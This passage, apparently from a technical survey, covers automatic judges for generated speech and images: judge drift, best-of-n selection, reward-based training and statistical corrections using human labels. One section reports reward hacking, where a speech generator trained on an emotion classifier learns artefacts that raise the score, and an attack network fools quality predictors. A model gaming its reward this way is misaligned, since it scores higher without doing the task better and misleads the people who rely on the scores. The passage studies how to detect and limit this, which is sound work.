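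When a team monitors a product continuously, a falling score can mean a worse product or a stricter judge. To tell which, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes a fixed set of human-labelled items into the stream of new ones. The product can't affect the fixed items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini version to another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A more common practice, running an ordinary significance test after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

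### New generators and an old judge

A fixed reference set contains only old outputs, so it can't show whether a judge has become less accurate on new generators. Researchers have to collect human ratings of the new generators' outputs to find out.

UTMOS, which predicts listeners' ratings of speech, did reassuringly well on systems newer than those it was trained on. It learned from synthetic speech made by systems from 2020 or earlier. *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) compared it with 25 listeners on 4,000 clips from 24 more recent systems, some of which generated speech from text while others compressed and rebuilt recordings. UTMOS's Pearson correlation with the listeners' naturalness ratings was 0.65 at the utterance level and 0.96 at the system level. The listeners rated eight of the systems above the original human recordings, which contain some background noise,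 and so did UTMOS.

Huang, Sanders and Cooper call the result highly unexpected. To explain it, they argue that new methods don't guarantee better speech. Much of the older training data is high-quality speech in a single voice, which is easier to produce than an imitation of an arbitrary speaker. Current systems may therefore sound no better in absolute terms than the best older ones.

The wide range of quality also raises the correlation. Three systems sounded very poor, with average ratings below 1.5. Without them, the system-level correlation, calculated from the published averages, falls from 0.96 to about 0.90. Among the 11 sources that listeners rated above 3.9, it is about 0.78. A developer choosing between good systems therefore gets a less reliable ranking than 0.96 suggests. The result also concerns naturalness, not emotion, and UTMOS's successor couldn't detect speech whose emotion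 clashed with its words.

Automatic scores for images have moved much further from human judgment. *GenEval* (2023) introduced a widely used benchmark for image generators, with 553 prompts such as "a dining table". An object detector checks whether the requested objects are in the picture, and CLIP checks their colours. In 2023, together they agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

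Two years later, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human annotations of pictures from eight generators. For seven of them, the table shows the percentage of pictures that matched the prompt according to the automatic judge and according to people.

| Generator | GenEval's judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
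| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The judge's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues note that papers often claim an advance based on a difference of two or three points. The error also changed the ranking, since people put Gemini first and the judge put it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

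The cause is domain shift. The object detector learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It recognised a table from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but found no dining table in Bagel's picture. Newer generators draw objects in more varied ways, so the judge fails more of their correct pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures from one recent method that the old judge had failed, and it passed 190 of them. It didn't re-examine pictures that the old judge had passed, so the result doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

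A judge can drift this much and still correlate very highly with people. Across all eight generators, GenEval's scores correlate with people's at about 0.98, because both rise steeply from the oldest models to the newest. The 0.96 for UTMOS is therefore weaker evidence against drift than it appears, and a test for drift should also compare the systems that are close together.

The drift also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. When the researchers added detail to the prompts, as many current generators do, people passed about 95% to 97% of the pictures from the four newest models.

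Newer judges also drift. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision-language models, released between August 2024 and September 2025, that can answer questions about a picture. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each model agreed well with people on generators released before it and less well on later ones. Asking a separate question about each object, colour and relation reduced the decline. A team that judges emotional speech also has reason to repeat its comparison with listeners when it adopts a new generator, because emotion2vec's accuracy already differs widely between current generators.

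### Choosing the best of several clips

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is to generate several clips of each sentence and keep the one that scores highest, which leaves the generator unchanged.

Let *J* be the judge's score for a clip and *L* the average rating a large panel would give it, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are normally distributed with correlation *ρ*, then:

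*L* = *ρJ* + √(1 − *ρ*²) · *e*

Here *e* is the part of the listeners' rating unrelated to the judge's score, and it averages zero. Selecting clips by *J* has no effect on *e*, so the chosen clip's expected listener rating is *ρ* times its expected judge score.

The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If judge and listener scores correlate at *ρ* = 0.5, the clip the judge scores highest out of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in judge score and 0.88 above it in listener score.

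| Clips per sentence | Judge's gain | Listeners' gain, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

Listeners benefit half as much as the judge's score suggests. Generating 64 clips instead of 16 adds only 0.29 standard deviations for them.

The relevant correlation is the one among clips of the same sentence from the same generator, which is usually lower than a correlation pooled across many systems, such as the 0.65 for UTMOS.

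### Training on the judge's score

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward. The generator produces several clips of a sentence, an emotion classifier returns the probability of the target emotion for each, and training makes the generator more likely to produce clips like those that scored highest. This repeats thousands of times.

Training a generator against a judge can give worse results than using the judge to select clips, because training changes what the generator produces. Selection can pick only clips that the original generator would have made anyway, and the correlation of 0.5 applies to those clips. Training can make a very rare kind of clip common, and the correlation may not hold for that kind.

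For example, suppose the judge's score is *q* + 2*a* and the listeners' rating is *q* − *a*, where *q* is how well a clip conveys the emotion and *a* is the amount of an artefact such as mouth clicks. If *q* has a standard deviation of 1 in the original clips and *a* only 0.1, the judge and the listeners correlate at about 0.96. If training then raises *q* by 0.2 and *a* by 1, the judge's score rises by 2.2 and the listeners' rating falls by 0.8. The high correlation didn't reveal this problem because the artefact hardly varied before training.

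Reward hacking is when a generator exploits flaws in its reward to score higher without doing the task better. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found this in Mandarin emotional speech. The study trained the TTS model CosyVoice2 with DiffRO, a method that uses the emotion classifier's internal calculations to find the changes that raise the reward fastest. The trained model produced unnatural mouth clicks and harsh consonants that the classifier rewarded.

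Wang and colleagues then trained a more robust classifier. They softened its training labels to make it less confident, mixed pairs of recordings to smooth the boundaries between emotions, and trained it on deliberately perturbed embeddings. Twenty listeners rated 50 clips from each system on scales of 1 to 5.

| System | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
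| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Trained with the ordinary classifier | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Trained with the robust classifier | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Reward from the ordinary classifier helped listeners hear emotion but did not improve naturalness, which was 0.11 below that of the fine-tuned system. That drop is within the margins of error, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of damage. The robust classifier's 0.20 lead in naturalness over the ordinary one is a firmer result. This is the clearest case here of an emotion classifier's reward helping listeners, but it involves only one male speaker, and the researchers used the same 10,000 recordings to improve the classifier and to train the generator.

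Other experiments show larger disagreements between reward scores and listener ratings. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) trained a TTS system for older adults with a reward model trained on expert recordings. In a published example, the reward model gave two generated clips 3.50 and 3.67 but the real recording only 2.67. The trained system's speech had longer durations and more silences, and listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings in the study. A revised reward model, together with more text and a reward for pronunciation, raised the ratings significantly.

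*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) rewarded a speech generator for output that speech recognition software could transcribe accurately. The speech stayed intelligible but became nearly monotone, because the reward didn't depend on melody. Further training on human choices between pairs of clips, 200 pairs per round, restored the melody, and listeners ranked the resulting system highest.

Preference training can also work without a judge. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-LiPO*, trained a TTS model on ranked lists of clips of the same sentence. A rule ranked the clip with the requested emotion and intensity first, then the same emotion at other intensities, then neutral speech, then a different emotion. Five listeners preferred the model's emotional expression in 78% to 81% of comparisons with two systems trained on pairs of clips, and in 90% of comparisons with the original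 CosyVoice. They preferred its speech quality in 79% to 94% of comparisons.

emotion2vec had no part in the rewards, so it could serve as a held-out classifier, and it gave much less credit for the improvement. Its accuracy on the requested emotions was 25.1% for CosyVoice and 27.6% for Emo-LiPO. After fine-tuning on the study's own data, the figures were 29.9% and 39.5%. A team that relied on the off-the-shelf version might have missed an improvement that listeners heard easily.

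### Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A common precaution limits how far training can move the generator. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from those of the model before this stage of training. Training maximises reward − *β* · divergence, so a larger *β* keeps the generator closer to its starting point. The penalty makes extreme outputs less likely, but it can still allow a harmful artefact that needs only a small change.

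Another precaution is to combine rewards, because optimizing for emotion alone can make the spoken words less accurate. In an ablation in *HPRO* (2026), a system trained without emotion rewards had the lowest word error rate, 3.80%, but little expressiveness. The full combination had the strongest emotion scores and an error rate of 4.02%, while a version that used only clip-level emotion rewards had an error rate of 4.35%. All these figures come from automatic measures.

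Some reward models are easier to exploit than others. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained a small network to raise a quality predictor's rating by making slight changes to recordings. They counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The attack succeeded on 90% of clips for NISQA and 6% for UTMOS. A single failed attack is weak evidence that a predictor is safe, because against one predictor, five attackers that differed only in their random starting values had success rates from 0% to 38%.

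A second judge developed separately from the first, such as SenseVoice in the EmoSteer-TTS study, can help reveal reward hacking or rule it out, but it can also miss the problem. Alavi and Williamson trained a speech denoiser with a quality predictor as the reward. The reward rose while measures that compare the output with the clean original fell. Three other predictors did not detect the damage. NISQA and UTMOS scores rose, and DNSMOS scores fell by about the same amount regardless of the reward.

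UTMOS and the reward model were both trained on the BVCC ratings, which explains part of this failure. NISQA was trained on different data but is the easiest of the four to fool. The measures that did respond need a clean recording of the same speech for comparison, and none exists when a TTS system reads a new sentence. A second judge is therefore most useful when it differs from the reward model in its training data and encoder, and when the team has checked that it responds to the likely artefacts.

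Only listeners can settle whether the speech improved. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, but they cite an earlier system tuned for PESQ, a standard quality measure. It achieved a state-of-the-art PESQ score but did very poorly with listeners. Small listening tests at regular intervals during training can catch this problem early. One listener can compare 200 pairs in under two hours at 30 seconds per pair.

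In the test, listeners should compare the current generator with the version from before training, on the same sentences, and judge naturalness as well as emotion. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a question about emotion alone would have shown only progress. The test should also include some of the clips with the highest rewards, which are the most likely to contain artefacts that fool the judge, and their results should be reported separately from those for a random sample. If the reward keeps rising but listeners no longer prefer the newer version, the team can return to the last version listeners preferred.

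## Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A team can still use a judge that makes mistakes if it corrects the judge's score. People label a small sample of the clips, and the team compares their labels with the judge's to estimate the correction for all the clips. The Rogan-Gladen estimator bases the correction on the judge's error rates, while prediction-powered inference uses the average difference between the human labels and the judge's.

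### Solving for the true share

Sensitivity, *s*, is the recall *r* from the first section, the share of truly angry clips that the judge labels angry. Specificity, *c*, is 1 − *f*, the share of the other clips that it correctly doesn't label angry. In these terms, a system whose true share of angry clips is *p* has the expected score:

*q* = *s* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *p*)

The team knows *q* and wants *p*, so it solves the equation for *p*:

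*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If *s* = 0.8, *c* = 0.9 and the judge labels 52% of the clips angry, then *p* = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60.

The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge. For a judge that guesses at random, it is 0 and the formula is undefined. When J is small, small errors in the estimates of *s* and *c* cause large errors in *p*.

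The formula can also give impossible answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that decides whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others, so *s* is 0.871 and *c* is 0.968. If it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, which is its false-alarm rate, the formula would give a negative share, and the researchers set such values to zero. For the confidence intervals, they resampled whole papers 10,000 times. They also drew new values of *s* and *c* each time, because they had only 164 labelled pairs to estimate them.

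With several emotions, there is one equation for each label. The share of clips that the judge labels angry is a sum over all emotions, in which each term is the emotion's true share times the fraction of its clips that the judge labels angry. In matrix form, **q** = M**p**, where **q** holds the labelled shares, **p** the true shares, and M the judge's labelling rates. The corrected shares are **p** = M⁻¹**q**.

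The invented confusion matrix in the first section has recalls of 95% for neutral, 60% for angry and 40% for sad. If a system's clips are 30% neutral, 50% angry and 20% sad, the judge labels about 57% of them neutral, 31% angry and 12% sad. Applying the inverse of the matrix to the judge's shares recovers the true shares.

The inversion needs many human labels, because a judge with eight emotions has 56 error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated 1,000 ratings on a six-step scale, a judge that favoured the middle steps, and 200 human-labelled items. The judge put 312 items in a category that should have had 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. In two of the six categories, though, the corrected count was about as far from the truth as the raw one. The corrected counts also varied two to five times as much between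 runs as the raw ones.

A team that only wants to know whether clips match the requested emotion can treat each requested emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and use the simpler formula instead of the matrix.

### When the better system scores lower

As the first section showed, a judge can rank the better system second if it misses more of that system's angry clips. In the example below, B is the better system, and the last two rows show the scores after two kinds of correction.

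| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of angry clips, *p* | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity, *s* | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Specificity, *c* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's score, *q* | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the false gap from 7 points to 10. A judge can overrate one system and underrate another, as the classifier in Corrêa and colleagues' study did, so a team has to measure the judge's error rates separately on each system's clips.

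*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same reversal in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and two other models judged whether each answer was correct. On biology, Gemma 3's true lead in accuracy was 4.8 points. The table gives its estimated lead in points.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
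|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Both judges were much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. The confidence intervals for the raw scores and for the shared correction excluded the true lead, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide.

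On mathematics, the two models were almost tied (a true lead of 0.3 points), and the judges' J did not differ significantly between them. With the shared correction, Gemma 3 still appeared 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. A team can't assume that two systems share error rates just because a small sample shows no significant difference.

### Adding the average human correction

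Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't require error rates. The estimate is the judge's average over many clips plus the average human-minus-judge difference over a few:

estimate = average judge label (many clips) + average (human label − judge label) (few clips)

Labels count as 1 for angry and 0 otherwise. Suppose system A produces 2,200 angry-request clips, and people label a random 200 of them. The judge labels all of them. In the sample of 200, the results are:

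| | Judge: angry | Judge: not angry |
|---|---|---|
| People: angry | 96 | 24 |
| People: not angry | 8 | 72 |

The judge's labels differ from the human labels on 32 clips, or 16% of the sample. People label 60% of the sample angry and the judge labels 52% angry, so the correction is +8 percentage points. If the judge also labels 52% of the other 2,000 clips angry, the corrected estimate is 60%.

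The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between samples. Its square is the sum of two variances, one for each average. The judge's labels contribute 0.52 × 0.48 / 2,000 = 0.000125. The differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154, which contributes 0.154 / 200 = 0.000768. The square root of the sum is 0.030, compared with √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035 for the 200 human labels alone. The combined estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 270 human labels. With the same 200 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimator has a standard error of about 0.040, which is worse than using the human labels alone.

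The method gains precision because the differences vary less than the labels themselves when the judge is usually right. A judge that is often wrong adds noise, and a tuned version called PPI++ limits the damage by giving the judge a weight, *λ*:

estimate = average human label + *λ* · (judge's average on the 2,000 − judge's average on the 200)

With *λ* = 1 this is the original method, and with *λ* = 0 it does not use the judge. In the example, the best *λ* is about 0.61. The table has the same true share (0.60), judge's average (0.52) and numbers of clips as before.

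| Judge and people disagree on | Standard error, original method | Standard error, tuned | Human labels that would match the tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of clips | 0.024 | 0.022 | 494 |
| 16% | 0.030 | 0.026 | 350 |
| 25% | 0.037 | 0.030 | 260 |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.032 | 234 |

When the judge disagrees with people on more than about 22% of clips, the original method is less precise than the 200 human labels alone, which give a standard error of 0.035. The tuned method is still slightly more precise than those labels, but at 30% disagreement the judge improves precision only as much as 34 extra human labels would.

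Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels the tuned method is as precise as any such estimator can be in large samples, and that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is less precise than the original method unless the judge is perfect. In small samples, estimating *λ* from the same few labels adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the judge's correlation with people is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This minimum is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200.

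Prediction-powered inference also works for ratings. If a predictor rates 2,000 of a system's clips 3.90 on average, and listeners rate a random 200 of the system's clips 0.25 lower on average than the predictor does, the corrected average is 3.65.

A team might also use the human labels to fine-tune the judge, but it then can't use the same labels in the ordinary way to measure the correction, because the judge has been trained on them and its errors on them will look too small. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, solve this with cross-fitting. They split the labelled items into equal groups, adapt the model on all but one group, measure its errors on the group left out, and repeat for every group.

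### What the corrections assume

The clips that people label have to be a random sample. If the team in the example asked people to check only the clips the judge had labelled angry, they would find 8 false alarms among 104 clips and none of the 24 misses. The correction would be −0.08 instead of +0.08, giving an estimate of 0.44 instead of 0.60. Removing clips that listeners found unclear also makes the sample unrepresentative. A team may label some kinds of clip more often than others, but only if it knows each clip's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that this chance must also be above zero for every item.

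The labelled clips also have to come from the same conditions as the rest, but the two methods rely on different things staying the same. Suppose a new version of system A raises the true share of angry clips from 0.60 to 0.80 while the judge's error rates stay at *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9. The judge's score rises to 0.66. Adding the old correction of 0.08 gives 0.74, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.80, the true share. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But the formula loses this advantage if the new version also changes the error rates, as a new synthetic voice may do, and only new human labels can show whether they have changed.

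Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so they estimate what the panel would say. But listeners disagree about emotion, and a single listener and a majority of five can label the same clip differently. Two teams with different panels can therefore get different corrected scores for the same system. Lee and colleagues suggest that where people disagree systematically, researchers may need to define the target as a distribution of human judgments. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method for human labels that contain random mistakes, but the method requires several labels per item.

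If most listeners make the same mistake, such as hearing an emotion because the rating form names it, the corrected score will include that mistake. Some clips, such as a single word that could be sarcastic only in context, may also lack the information needed for any true label.

### Tests on real data

The strongest tests come from comparisons of text, where researchers have enough human labels to hide most of them and check whether a method recovers the full result. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 votes, they used 10% of the votes to correct two language-model judges, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected judge's 90% confidence interval, which should contain the true win rate 90% of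 the time, never contained it.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Tuned version | 0.27–0.30 |

The intervals from all three methods contained the true win rate about as often as they should, or more often, but an interval of width 0.76 is too wide to help choose a model. The usual formula would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing, even with tuning. In three of the six combinations, *s* + *c* was only 1.14, which is close to guessing.

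Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with Chatbot Arena votes on six older models. Their version of the Rogan-Gladen correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human votes alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses has to be right about 85% of the time just to match the precision of human votes alone, and at that accuracy it does so only when the true win rate is one half. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on human votes alone on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

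Fiedler's biology questions were a harder test of the tuned method because the judges were very inaccurate on one model's answers. The method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead with both judges, but it estimated the lead at about 14 to 15 points, three times the true figure. One of the two intervals excluded the true lead.

Results for machine translation are more favourable. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems in six public datasets, using 20 to 200 human-scored sentences and 800 scored only by a metric. With the metric GEMBA alone, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. After the prediction-powered correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

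Gao and colleagues also give a rule for how many human labels this saves. When automatically judged items are plentiful, the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score *differences* for the two systems on the same sentence. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, and 0.3 saves 9%. The judge's ability to tell two systems apart on the same sentence therefore matters more than a high correlation across many systems.

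In the paper, having both systems translate the same sentences was better in nearly every case. With different sentences, the variance of the corrected estimate rose by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. The paper also warns that with few human labels, the standard significance test can show differences that don't exist. It recommends a permutation test, which uses random sign changes instead of a normal approximation.

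Researchers have barely used these methods on speech. Vadlamani and colleagues corrected the measured word error rate of speech recognition software on Yoruba-accented English, which involves neither synthetic speech nor listeners' opinions. Their finding that precision improves less when the model comes from a different domain is still relevant to emotion judges. No published study appears to have used either method to correct an emotion classifier's scores for a TTS system.

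*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, collected 869 human labels on the answers of five configurations. People passed 61.9% of the judged items and the judge passed 60.2%, which implies a correction of +1.7 points. If the labels were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points for the whole set and about 6 points for each configuration, so the sample is too small to show whether the judge favours one configuration over another by a few points. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) found that the reliability of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges depended on the quality being judged and on the evaluation setup, so a correction measured for one question can't be reused for another.

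### A protocol

1. **Pilot.** Choose a judge trained on speech similar to the clips, as Cooper and colleagues advise for quality predictors, and have people label about 50 clips per system. Use these clips to fix the judge's prompt, labels and threshold, and to estimate how often it disagrees with people. Keep them out of the final correction. *FormBharo* (2026), which tests a voice agent that fills in forms, follows this pattern. Its developers revised the judges' prompts until they matched human labels on 50 tests, then checked them on 50 new ones, where they again matched every label. Even a perfect result on 50 tests is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

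2. **Human sample.** Use the pilot to decide how many labels to collect. In the example with systems A and B, an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap takes about 240 human labels per system with the tuned method and ten times as many judged clips, or about 350 with human labels alone. A 5-point gap takes roughly four times as many. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for such calculations. Draw the clips at random from each system, use the same sentences for all systems, and ask listeners to name the emotion without telling them the target. Decide in advance how to combine their answers.

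3. **Agreement.** Calculate sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals, next to the listeners' agreement with each other. If J is close to zero for any system, rely on the human labels. If it differs between systems, the raw scores are unsafe for comparing them.

4. **Correction.** Apply the tuned method to each system separately, or to the differences between systems on each sentence. Use a bootstrap that resamples whole sentences, and recalculate *λ* each time so that the interval includes the uncertainty about it. Publish the raw, corrected and human-only scores side by side, with the number of human labels behind each. As Fiedler advises, state whether the systems share a correction and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. If the corrected and human-only intervals are equally wide, the judge has not helped.

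5. **Re-check.** Draw a new human sample when the judge, the generator, the sentences or the listeners' question changes, and at intervals during any training that uses the judge's score as a reward.
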